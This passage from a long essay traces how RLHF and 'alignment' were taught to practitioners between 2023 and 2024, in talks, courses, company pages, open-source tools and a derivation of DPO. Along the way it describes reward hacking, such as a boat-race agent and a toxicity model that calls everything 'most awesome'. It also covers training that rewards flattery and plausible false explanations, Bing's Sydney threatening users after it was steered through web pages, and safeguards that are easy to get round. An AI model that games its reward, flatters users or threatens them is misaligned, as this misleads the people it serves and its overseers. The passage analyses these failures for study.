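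He puts most weight on the third reason, which concerns questions that a model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a labeller writes the correct answer to an obscure question. If the model already has the fact, training teaches it to use it. If it doesn't, training teaches it to give a confident answer anyway, and the better this generalises, the more the model makes things up. The labeller can't avoid this, because nobody knows in advance which facts the model has. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers instead, so it should penalise invented ones over time.

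Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a mistake. The logic is easy to put in numbers. Let $c$ be the score for a correct answer, $a$ the score for abstaining and $-w$ the score for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right does better by answering when

$$p > \frac{a + w}{c + w}$$

With $c = 4$, $a = 1$ and $w = 4$, the model should answer only if it is more than 62.5% likely to be right. If the labellers miss half of the wrong answers and score them as correct, a wrong answer earns 0 on average. The threshold then drops to 25%, so training that was meant to discourage guessing rewards it.

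The argument therefore depends on a scorer who can tell true from false. Goldberg states this assumption when he discusses negative feedback, where he supposes a teacher who always answers truthfully. He treats it as reasonable for a theoretical argument, and it is, but the assumption fails when people can't check the model's work.

The InstructGPT evidence against Goldberg does not test his main claim, which is about questions the model answers without a source text. In Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works*, from mid-2023, Lambert points out that the reinforcement learning step made InstructGPT make up more information than the supervised model did, and Cho mentions this too. But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the model is given the source text, and Goldberg himself says that supervised training works very well in that case.

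In the note, Goldberg reasons carefully about honesty, which belongs to every sense of alignment. He evidently didn't need that word to explain why RLHF matters, since he uses it only in a parenthesis, where he remarks that some people call fine-tuning "aligning" the model with a desired behaviour.

### "It just works better"

In *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May 2023, Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, took developers through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning (Karpathy, 2023). He said pretraining takes 99% of the computing. He never used the word "alignment" in the half-hour or so he spent on training, and mentioned only briefly that companies ask labellers to be helpful, truthful and harmless.

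Karpathy's reason for doing RLHF was that it "just works better", meaning that people prefer the answers. He didn't think the field had agreed on why, but he offered one possible explanation, that judging is easier than writing. A contractor may be unable to write a good haiku about paperclips but can pick the best of several. The example works well because a haiku has no hidden faults. Judging a program may also be easier than writing one, but it can still be hard. Shortly before, Karpathy had shown three attempts at a program that checks for palindromes, and warned that comparing answers to a single prompt can take people hours.

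He said the drawback of RLHF was lost variety, because an RLHF model puts more of its probability on a few outputs. He still preferred a base model for tasks such as inventing new Pokémon names from a list of seven. One listener, in a write-up titled *State of GPT* (2023), singled out this point as something they hadn't realised. Another wrote in *Build Talk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that their biggest lesson was that it helps to ask a model for an expert's answer, because it imitates bad writing as well as good. Both listeners took away advice about using models, though two people are too few to generalise from.

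Karpathy also showed a ranking of chatbots by a team at Berkeley. GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 took the top three places, and he noted that all three were RLHF models, while the rest, to his knowledge, had only had supervised fine-tuning. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the companies behind those three models also had stronger base models and much more money for data, but an audience would naturally credit RLHF for the difference.

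Until mid-2023, Lambert answered "no one knows" when people asked him why RLHF worked. By then he had come to see it as a kind of style transfer, with a filter for harmful topics and some "gentle bug squashing" of odd formatting and repeated phrases. He warned readers that it doesn't check subtle facts or give a model new basic abilities. This was a much smaller claim than he had made about six months earlier, when he described RLHF as aligning models with complex human values.

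In July 2023 Lambert gave a tutorial at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, with Dmitry Ustalov, a specialist in data labelling. Ustalov asked who wanted to do reinforcement learning from human feedback, and everyone in the room raised a hand. When he asked who wanted to label the data, five or perhaps ten hands stayed up. His half of the tutorial covered labelling. He explained human feedback as the way to "align the models with our preferences", since a computer doesn't know what helpful, harmless and honest mean.

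Ustalov sees the core difficulty as getting annotators to understand a task the same way its designer does. He recommends breaking hard tasks into small ones and mixing in "golden" tasks with known answers to catch careless workers. Researchers on scalable oversight also break hard tasks down, but because nobody can judge the whole result. Golden tasks don't solve that problem, because someone has to know the right answer first.

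Schulman, an OpenAI founder, probably gave the most searching talk at the conference. Lambert summarises it in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. Schulman told the practitioners there that a chatbot gets worse when developers optimise too hard against the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with summaries. He suggested, among other things, using AI to help the labellers. The problem he described was close to the original safety problem. His talk reached fewer people than Karpathy's because the conference kept the recording behind a paywall.

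The same newsletter issue has Lambert's reaction to the survey of RLHF's problems by Casper and colleagues. He was glad that it existed and expected it to get many graduate students started. He thought it often mislabelled tractable problems as fundamental and fundamental ones as tractable, and presented faults of the current technical setup as future problems. His favourite item was the one about optimal reinforcement learning agents tending to accumulate power, but he did not discuss it further. So by the summer of 2023 the best-known explainer of RLHF was pointing readers to catastrophic risk as one interesting item in a long list.

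| Explanation | What RLHF is for | What "aligned" means | Limits named | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, December 2022 | Scoring text when nobody can write a formula for quality | Matching "complex human values" | Harmful or false text, cost, disagreement | Absent |
| Goldberg, April 2023 | Discouraging made-up answers | Showing a desired behaviour | Weak training signal, too many "I don't know" answers | Absent |
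| Karpathy, May 2023 | Answers that people prefer | Word not used | Less varied output | Absent from the part on training |
| Lambert and Ustalov, July 2023 (Ustalov's half) | Making models helpful, harmless and honest | Matching "our preferences" | Quality and cost of labelling | Absent |
| Cho, October 2023 | Teaching safety, hedging and friendliness | Following people's intended goals, preferences or ethics | Subjective preferences, gaming the reward model | Only as a monster in a cartoon |

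### How much of ChatGPT's success was RLHF?

Many people concluded that RLHF was what had made ChatGPT work. Eric Mitchell of Stanford, one of the researchers behind DPO, called it "the key method behind ChatGPT's capabilities" in a talk abstract. In April 2023, doctoral student Christopher Rytting tried to temper the enthusiasm in *RLHF Is Not a Magic Wand for Alignment* (Rytting, 2023), a guest essay on an investor's blog. He describes the hype as "a fever, verging on the mystic" and reports claims on Twitter that some general alignment in GPT-4 would end prompt engineering.

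Rytting suspects that RLHF sounds reassuring partly because the word "human" in its name suggests that someone responsible is in control. He checked the InstructGPT appendix to see who these humans were, and found that three quarters of the labellers were under 35 and none had a PhD. If alignment means something like "does what we want", he asks, then who are "we"? This is a good question about the second sense of "alignment", but he doesn't discuss the third.

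Christiano (2023), one of RLHF's inventors, made the sharper challenge in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* in January 2023. He wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF and that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially. In the discussion that followed, he said that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought it mattered more that ordinary users could easily try ChatGPT and talk to it directly, and that the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

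Christiano had a stake in this answer. Critics in the safety community were accusing RLHF researchers of speeding up AI, and the less RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT, the weaker the charge. His main opponent in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by around $10 billion and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano estimated that the release would bring very powerful AI one to four weeks sooner, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

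Christiano's evidence was head-to-head tests he had seen between two OpenAI models, in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002. According to course slides from UT Austin, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation alone and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model, so comparing them looks like a fair test of reinforcement learning. It is a weaker test of human feedback, because text-davinci-002 imitated examples that someone had chosen for scoring seven out of seven.

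Habryka replied that RLHF is far more flexible than supervised fine-tuning. He said that writing enough good dialogues to keep a chatbot away from controversial statements would have been painful, and that such statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem had been that their underlying models were much weaker, but he conceded that supervised fine-tuning gives worse results.

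Within weeks, commenters in the thread had what looked like a natural experiment. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, soon threatened and insulted users. Habryka argued that Microsoft had used the next best alternative to RLHF and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. Another commenter added that average scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves once thousands of people try to break it. That seems right, and it's the best reason to doubt Christiano's comparison. But Habryka acknowledged that the claim about Sydney's training came from another forum user's guesses. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as reading live web pages, which users exploited to steer it.

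In 2026 Ngo sided with Habryka in *What just happened?*, which states as fact the earlier guess that Sydney "wasn't trained with RLHF". Ngo also cites the finding that the smallest InstructGPT beat the large GPT-3, but he misreads the large GPT-3 as a supervised model. If he were right, the result would badly undermine Christiano's position, because it would mean that adding reinforcement learning improves a model trained by imitation more than a hundredfold increase in size does.

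The mistake probably came from the InstructGPT paper's first figure, which Ngo cites. The figure compares every model with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, but in the caption and abstract, the small model's win is over plain GPT-3. Cho makes a related claim about the same results, that even the smallest RLHF model beat the largest supervised one. A reader might try to infer this from the plotted points, but the paper doesn't list it among its findings.

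In a more useful comparison, InstructGPT's answers beat those of the large supervised model about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So reinforcement learning improved substantially on imitation, at least in the judgment of OpenAI's labellers. Ngo mentions an objection from Beth Barnes, an AI evaluation researcher, that the small model's result is probably overfitted because OpenAI was training against labellers. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which partly answers her objection. But OpenAI hired them through the same vendors, and they did the same kind of rating task, so their preferences don't establish what ordinary users would have chosen.

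Christiano's "very similar" therefore looks too strong, and so does "the key method". Settling the question would require comparing ChatGPT with a version trained only by imitation on equally good dialogues, which nobody outside OpenAI could do. A clear preference among labellers doesn't rule out that ChatGPT would have become popular without RLHF, because of its free chat window and much better base model.

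Either way, the dispute was about usefulness and commercial success. A practitioner who had learned that RLHF aligns models and that it made ChatGPT work could easily conclude that alignment was a technique with a proven record. Christiano had tried to prevent this conclusion. He defended his own work on RLHF but asked readers to reject any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and said that research on the method has to show that it addresses important failures.

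## Courses, lectures and company pages, 2023 to 2024

From mid-2023 practitioners could learn RLHF from a course, with videos, a quiz and code to run. Most of these lessons begin with a model that was trained on the internet and behaves badly, then present RLHF as the way to give it the human values people want. The learner then runs the training and watches a score improve. Christiano had warned in January against associating RLHF too loosely with alignment, but by June the title of one lesson linked the two.

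### "Aligning models with human values"

The lesson is part of a three-week course by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company Andrew Ng founded. In AWS's launch announcement, *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, one of the four instructors recommends the course to data scientists and engineers who want to build applications, and mentions input from Hugging Face. A learner's notes, *Week 3 Part 1*, reproduce the RLHF lesson almost word for word. Huang (2023) wrote down the same title and opening list on 29 June 2023 in *Generative AI with LLMs Week 3 (1)*, so the lesson had this form from the start.

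The instructors begin with models "behaving badly", by which they mean toxic language, combative replies and detailed information about dangerous topics. They attribute this behavior to the internet text that models learn from. Their remedy is helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), which they describe as principles that guide developers in "the responsible use of AI". Askell and colleagues had chosen HHH as a baseline for research that would eventually involve much stronger systems. The instructors omit that purpose and present HHH as something like a list of product requirements.

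The instructors teach the mechanics well. In their worked example, a user complains that their house is too hot, and a labeller ranks three answers. The best one suggests something that would cool the house. The instructors suppose that the labeller might give the lowest rank to the answer that disagrees with the user. That's reasonable here, but labellers who do this habitually will train the model to flatter users. The sample instructions tell labellers to judge how correct and informative an answer is, and let them check facts online. This is good advice as long as the facts are easy to look up.

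From there on, "aligned" refers to a score. The instructors call an answer with a reward of 0.24 more aligned, and one with a reward of −0.53 less aligned. Training stops when the model reaches a chosen threshold, for example for helpfulness, or after a set number of steps, such as 20,000. The instructors call the resulting model a "human-aligned LLM".

The lesson does cover reward hacking, where a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. In the example, a developer wants a less toxic model, and the model completes "This product is" with "complete garbage". After some training, it may call everything the "most awesome, most incredible" thing, or produce ungrammatical nonsense that scores well. The instructors address this with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. As in the Hugging Face guide, anyone who reads these outputs can see what went wrong.

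In the exercise, learners take FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google that can already summarise dialogues, and train it with PPO to write less toxic summaries. The reward comes from Facebook's ready-made hate-speech classifier, not from people comparing summaries, so the only human feedback is whatever labels the classifier was trained on.

The classifier gives each summary two raw scores, $n$ for "not hate" and $h$ for "hate". The reward is $n$. To judge success, learners compare the average toxicity of summaries before and after training, where toxicity is the probability of hate:

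$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,n-h}}$$

A summary with $n = 2$ and $h = -1$ has a toxicity of about 4.7%. If training raises $n$ to 4 and $h$ stays the same, toxicity falls to about 0.7%. When the same classifier is used for both training and testing, success in training leads to success in the test almost by arithmetic, and a model that had merely learned to write "most awesome" would pass too. The before-and-after comparison measures only how rarely a dialogue summary looks like hate speech, but AWS says it gives learners an intuition for how RLHF aligns a model "with human values and preferences".

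Learners didn't have to write much of the code themselves. In a July 2023 review on Coursera, which hosts the course, one complained that "you were just executing someone else's pre-baked code".

The last topic is constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to written principles. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of its answers fit the principles better, and those judgements replace human comparisons in the reinforcement learning stage. The instructors say the method is useful because a model trained to be helpful may explain how to hack into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and because human labelling takes large teams, sometimes thousands of people. Their heading for it, "Scaling human feedback", resembles the term "scalable oversight", but they describe a shortage of labour,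 which a company can fix by hiring. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where hiring doesn't help because none of the labellers can tell whether the work is right.

One quiz question, about how RLHF can align models with human preferences, teaches something misleading about what RLHF can reveal. One of the answers marked correct is that RLHF "can enhance the interpretability of generated text", because developers can train models to explain their decisions. In AI safety, interpretability usually means finding out what happens inside a model. Training a model to give explanations that people like is different, and it rewards a plausible false explanation as much as a true one.

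### Values you want to set

Google Cloud and DeepLearning.AI followed in late 2023 with *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a course of an hour and twelve minutes that has the same title as Lambert's textbook. Its teacher, Nikita Namjoshi, works with developers at Google Cloud. The course page calls RLHF "currently the main method for aligning LLMs with human values and preferences" and also recommends it for aligning models with values and preferences "specific to your use case".

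In his introduction to the course, Ng likewise says that RLHF can be useful to someone building "an application whose values you want to set". He treats those values as the developer's choice, like any other setting, although Ouyang and colleagues had worried at length about whose preferences their model learned.

The example shows how modest these values can be. When someone asks for the capital of France, a model can reply "Paris" or "Paris is the capital of France", and RLHF teaches it which reply people prefer. Both replies are true and harmless, so the choice is about style. Namjoshi says that RLHF suits tasks where the desired output is hard to describe and has no single correct answer. This is close to the practical motive of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, but it leaves out that paper's safety motive.

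In the code, the learner looks at a dataset of human preferences for the reward model and a dataset of prompts for reinforcement learning, then passes both to a ready-made Google pipeline that tunes Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Ng tells learners they don't need to know any reinforcement learning to get started.

Learners judge success by looking at loss curves, which show whether training reduced the quantity it was meant to reduce, and by comparing answers from the tuned model and the original to see which are better. These checks are well suited to ordinary work on an application. They would be a poor test of whether a model has anything like "human values", a phrase the course page uses for the same procedure.

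The introduction does say that RLHF "doesn't solve all of the problems of truthfulness and toxicity", but the only unsolved problems the course mentions concern the model's outputs.

### A harsher version at Stanford

Earlier in 2023, Jesse Mu, then a doctoral student, gave a much less comfortable account in *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mu, 2023), a lecture for CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing. He went from prompting to instruction tuning to RLHF, derived the basic update rule for reinforcement learning, and then spent several minutes on why the result might be bad.

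Mu began with an agent that OpenAI had trained on the score in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in the middle of the course collecting bonuses, crashing and on fire, without finishing the race. Mu called this AI misalignment. He thought it "even more naive" to believe that a single number could capture all human preferences than to use the game score as the reward. He suggested that chatbots make things up partly because training rewards them for seeming authoritative and helpful, whether or not they are right. He also said that nobody knows how the reward model works.

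Mu then passed on a warning from Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, that RLHF is the main tool for alignment but people supervise rewards badly. Liang's concern was that the method will probably produce agents that seem to do the right thing but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Ngo and colleagues start from the same problem. Mu also repeated a joke that prompting is the worst way to align an AI, instruction tuning the second worst and RLHF the third worst.

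He explained constitutional AI with the Wi-Fi example that AWS later used. He found it exciting, but said that it compounds every weakness he had listed "like 40,000 times" and that "we have no understanding of how safe this is". AWS's instructors presented constitutional AI as a way to save labour and reduce harm.

Mu did not warn of catastrophe. In his closing remarks he considered the view that scaling up RLHF might be the way to artificial general intelligence, and named invented facts, size and computing cost as obstacles. Still, his students heard that labellers can be fooled, which most people who learned RLHF from a company course did not. Some people at Stanford could also hear Leike in person at a separate seminar, *Language and Human Alignment*.

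Other lecturers borrowed the material. Yang, whose slides credit CS224N and the Hugging Face guide, repeats Lambert's question about a loss function for what is safe or ethical and Mu's point about chatbots that only seem authoritative. She adds her own questions about who gives the feedback, whose values it represents and which culture they come from. A later Edinburgh lecture, Lapata's *Aligning LLMs with human values*, opens with the same two complaints about instruction tuning as Yang's slides, that good answers are expensive to collect and that creative writing has no right answer. This reuse gave students in different countries much the same explanation of why RLHF was needed.

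### The third stage of training

Practitioners who preferred reading had two long newsletter articles. One, Raschka's *LLM Training*, divides the making of a chatbot into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and "alignment", which makes the model answer more helpfully and safely. Raschka writes that people "commonly" regard the last stage as the alignment step. Even so, once "alignment" is the name of a stage, a model counts as aligned simply because it has gone through that stage.

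Raschka explains engineering choices that affect safety well. He notes that Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and combined their scores. This shows that helpfulness and safety can conflict, and that someone decides how much each counts. He also describes a study in which an AI system's ratings worked about as well as people's, but cautions that preference tests only partly capture safety and truthfulness.

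In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe defines alignment as teaching a model to produce output that fits human desires. A developer picks criteria, such as helpfulness, factuality and safety, and trains for them. Wolfe describes safety as avoiding "unsafe" responses. The limits he lists are the cost of data, conflicts between criteria, instability and complexity.

Yet Wolfe also quotes, in full, a passage in which Stiennon and colleagues say that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their work. They wrote that summaries with invented facts are low-risk and easy to spot, but that more powerful systems will probably make subtler mistakes that matter more for safety. Wolfe admires their "incredible amount of foresight" because they intended to align AI with human desires in the long term, two years before ChatGPT, and because later work built on their method. Readers could find the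 warning about future systems in the quotation, but Wolfe discusses the passage as part of the history that led to ChatGPT.

Company pages and commercial courses use similar language. O'Reilly's *Aligning Large Language Models*, a live course for researchers, engineers and practitioners, advertises alignment as a way to make models act on human values and to prevent "potential biases and misuses".

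IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* covers a wider range of topics, from HHH, toxic text and leaks of private data to Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The current version cites research from late 2025, so it can't show what IBM told readers in 2024. IBM writes that alignment makes AI systems predictable and reliable in the short term, and that in the long term it is essential to avoiding or at least reducing existential dangers. IBM also says nobody can know for certain whether alignment can stop an AI apocalypse.

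IBM does include catastrophic risk, but treats it as an extreme case of the same task. The problem with this is clear from how IBM uses two terms from safety research. Safety researchers use "outer alignment" for whether the training objective rewards what the designers want, and "inner alignment" for whether the trained model ends up pursuing that objective or something else. IBM uses "outer alignment" for fine-tuning a model after pretraining, and "inner alignment" for putting values into the pretraining data. These definitions leave no term for the question of what a model is really trying to do. Someone who learned the terms from IBM would badly misunderstand Ngo and colleagues.

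The new meaning suits IBM's products. IBM calls alignment through pretraining more robust in theory, and cites its Granite models, trained on "enterprise-safe" data, as proof that training data can be filtered this way. The same page reports an experiment in which filtering alone made a model's safeguards easier to get round. Attempts succeeded 43.8% of the time when the model had trained only on the safest text, compared with 38.8% when it had trained on unfiltered text. Rewriting unsafe text to add context helped, as did adding examples of refusals and of moral reasoning.

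### The same guide on a safety syllabus

BlueDot Impact trains people to work on AI safety. Its page for a five-day course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, describes the focus as catastrophic risks from future AI systems. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* reports that even in early 2023, participants in BlueDot's longer alignment course spent one week on rewards that fail to capture what people want, one on models that learn the wrong goal, and two on scalable oversight.

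BlueDot Impact's course uses the same explanation of RLHF as everybody else, but the material around it is different. The reading list in *Unit 3* has the Hugging Face guide to RLHF, and the *Template Session Plan* (2024) includes a question on whether participants could explain an AWS diagram of RLHF. But the reading list puts the guide alongside the survey by Casper and colleagues, and participants have already spent a session on outer and inner misalignment in the safety researchers' sense.

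Before the RLHF session in March 2024, each participant planned how to train an assistant that writes in Wikipedia's house style. In the session, pairs discussed what would go wrong if the labellers didn't know the 50,000-word style guide, and how AI feedback might help. The exercise is a good, harmless example of the oversight problem, because wrong answers would look fine to anyone who hadn't read the guide.

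Participants then worked through ten chatbot faults. These included repeating the user's opinions back, wrong behaviour that looks right, refusing to say where to buy "coke", and the difficulty of rating a summary of a whole book. For each fault, they had to guess why RLHF might cause it, decide whether it was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or neither, and suggest a remedy. Finally, they tried to produce one in a real chatbot. BlueDot Impact had produced eight of the ten with ChatGPT 3.5.

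Participants finish the AWS exercise when a score improves, but to finish BlueDot Impact's they have to make a trained model fail. BlueDot's following week is on scalable oversight. The readings in *Unit 4* cover proposals such as having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge.

BlueDot's course has a slant too. Its participants apply because the subject already interests them, and when organisers tested a voting exercise on common arguments about AI safety, people agreed too much for a lively discussion. The list of faults also puts a silly refusal about cola next to errors that nobody can detect, although only the undetectable errors get worse as models improve. An engineer who needs a summariser within days has little use for a week on debate between AI systems.

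Casper and colleagues distinguish RLHF as an alignment strategy from RLHF as an engineering tool, and call for a concerted effort to examine how the two relate. The company courses were entitled to teach only the tool, but they misleadingly called it alignment. The AWS exercise could have been described accurately as "making a summariser less toxic", which would not have implied progress on a broader problem.

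| Explanation | What RLHF is for | What "aligned" means | Limits named | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and DeepLearning.AI, mid-2023 | Fixing toxic, aggressive and dangerous answers | HHH, in practice a high reward score | Reward hacking that anyone can see, cost of labelling | Absent |
| Namjoshi, late 2023 | Fitting a model to human values, or to an application's | Output that people prefer | Some remaining falsehood and toxicity | Absent |
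| Mu, 2023 | Getting from text prediction to an assistant | Doing what people actually care about | Fallible labellers, reward hacking, hidden errors | Close, but not discussed |
| Yang, undated | Scoring what is safe, ethical or acceptable | Satisfying human preferences | Unreliable preferences, whose values count | Absent |
| Raschka, from 2023 | More helpful and safer answers | Having gone through the third stage of training | Complexity, preference tests that miss some of safety | Absent |
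| Wolfe, undated | Output that users like | Meeting criteria the developer chooses | Cost, conflicting criteria, instability | Only in a quotation |
| IBM, 2025 or later | Correcting what a model learned in pretraining | Outputs that fit human values | Cost, flattery, safeguards that are easy to remove | Present, as a long-term aim of the same work |
| BlueDot Impact, March 2024 | Making current models behave relatively well | Having the right objective and really pursuing it | Ten faults, including errors that look correct | The reason for the course |

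These eight are a selection and no sample, so the table can't show how common each view was.

### How many people took the courses

The AWS course, *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, had by far the largest published audience figure. A mirror copy of its Coursera page, saved on 19 September 2024, lists 298,438 enrolments. A mirror is weaker evidence than the original, but the number is consistent with later counts on Coursera itself, which were 410,300 on 22 October 2025 and 436,084 on 19 May 2026. The Coursera version of Namjoshi's course had only 2,983 enrolments by 9 January 2026, but that count is a poor measure of its reach because learners could also take the course on DeepLearning.AI's own site.

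Many of those who enrolled will never have reached the RLHF lesson, which comes in the last week. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, cites completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. At those rates, between 6,000 and 45,000 people would have finished the AWS course by September 2024, and probably more, since it lasts only three weeks. In BlueDot's March 2024 course, 74% of participants attended the last taught session, but BlueDot selects its participants and they meet in small groups.

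Jones also found that hardly anyone did the optional reading, even though the participants had applied to study AI safety. Few of the extra items had more than 20 recorded readers, though some people may not have ticked off what they read. The Hugging Face guide left its safety papers to a reading list at the end, and it seems unlikely that many engineers read them.

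## Open-source tools that made "alignment" a training step, 2023 to 2024

By late 2023 an engineer with access to a few powerful chips could tune a chatbot in an afternoon, using free software and preference data. Some of the tools had "alignment" in their names. Their makers judged the results mostly by how highly another AI model rated the chatbots' answers.

### From research code to a single command

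OpenAI released the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019. Hugging Face listed three newer projects in its December 2022 guide. Hugging Face's own library, TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), trained models with PPO. CarperAI had expanded a copy of TRL into trlX, which could handle models of about 33 billion parameters but suited engineers who already worked at that scale. RL4LMs let researchers swap algorithms and reward functions.

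Microsoft made the procedure much easier in August 2023. Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, offered a single script that runs all three stages of the InstructGPT recipe. Apart from a setting for the hardware, the user types this:

`python train.py --actor-model facebook/opt-13b --reward-model facebook/opt-350m`

The script produces a 13-billion-parameter chatbot in 13.6 hours on eight A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips. A 1.3-billion-parameter model takes 2.2 hours on one smaller chip, and Yao and colleagues suggest training it over a lunch break. They advertise the larger model for under $300, but that covers only the computing for the reinforcement learning stage.

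The reward model in that command has 350 million parameters. Yao and colleagues use one of the same size, which they train in five minutes, for a 66-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot is almost 190 times the size of its reward model, far from the rough parity Hugging Face had suggested, but the command runs just as smoothly.

Yao and colleagues promise "ChatGPT-like models" and say little about values. In their sample conversation, someone asks the new model to explain Microsoft to a six-year-old, a request much like the one about the moon landing that GPT-3 had failed. They also include the extra training term that OpenAI had used to counter the alignment tax, and present it as a way to maintain scores on public benchmarks. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from early 2024 describes TRL just as plainly, as a set of tools for training language models with reinforcement learning.

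*The Alignment Handbook* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), another Hugging Face project, offers "robust recipes to align language models with human and AI preferences". The recipes cover supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best). Tunstall and colleagues mention gains in helpfulness and safety, and want to show people which metrics to track for the best performance.

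NVIDIA made the broadest claim, describing "model alignment algorithms" on its *NeMo Aligner* project page that make language models "more safe, harmless and helpful". Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) begin *NeMo-Aligner* by saying that developers must align models with human values to make them helpful and safe. In the introduction, they say that aligning models to follow instructions is critical for putting the models' capabilities to practical use, without mentioning that this is a different goal. They also list TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat as existing tools for "model alignment", a label that Hugging Face and Microsoft had not used when they introduced their software.

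Running alignment becomes routine once it is a function in a library. *LLM Alignment with Preference Learning*, a guide to another open-source library, Ludwig, tells users to run "alignment training" with the same command as ordinary fine-tuning, then shows them how to upload "the aligned model".

### Deriving DPO

PPO remained awkward to run even with good software. Shen and colleagues explain that it needs four models at once: the one being trained, a frozen copy for the penalty, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. The model being trained must also generate new answers throughout training, which took two thirds of the time in one of NVIDIA's runs with a 70-billion-parameter model.

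In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to avoid most of this. They start from the usual penalised RLHF objective. For a single prompt, write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The first step is to find the best possible $\pi$. Since $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

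$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator don't sum to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. It is the original model's distribution, shifted toward answers with high rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising an answer's reward by 0.1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

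Nobody can use this formula directly, because calculating $Z$ means adding up every possible answer to the prompt. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z$, and it cancels. Putting this difference into the loss for training a reward model gives the DPO loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

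$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +4 and the rejected one −6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled difference is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, the loss is about 0.31. If the log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 1.31, and the pair would affect the model almost three times as strongly.

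Log-ratios of −2 and −12 also give a loss of 0.31, even though both answers have become less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, and it falls as that gap grows.

DPO therefore needs two models, one of them frozen. It uses no separate reward model or critic, and the model doesn't generate answers during training. This saves compute, but DPO has the same optimum as the penalised RLHF objective, so if labellers prefer a convincing mistake, DPO will also train the model to make it.

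Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The comparison on dialogue is weaker because they used a ready-made PPO model from trlX's examples and couldn't get it to beat an untuned base model. That result may reflect how hard PPO was to run well more than its potential. They left open how DPO would perform on much larger models and whether it would also suffer from over-optimisation. Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast episode with Lambert, calls DPO the "GPU Poor" version of RLHF and names Mistral-Instruct and Intel's Neural Chat among the models that used it.

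### Zephyr: preferences without people

DPO still needed preference data, which Hugging Face had described as too expensive for most academic labs. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) avoided this expense by using judgements from AI models. Lambert was on the team behind it, which called itself H4, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy".

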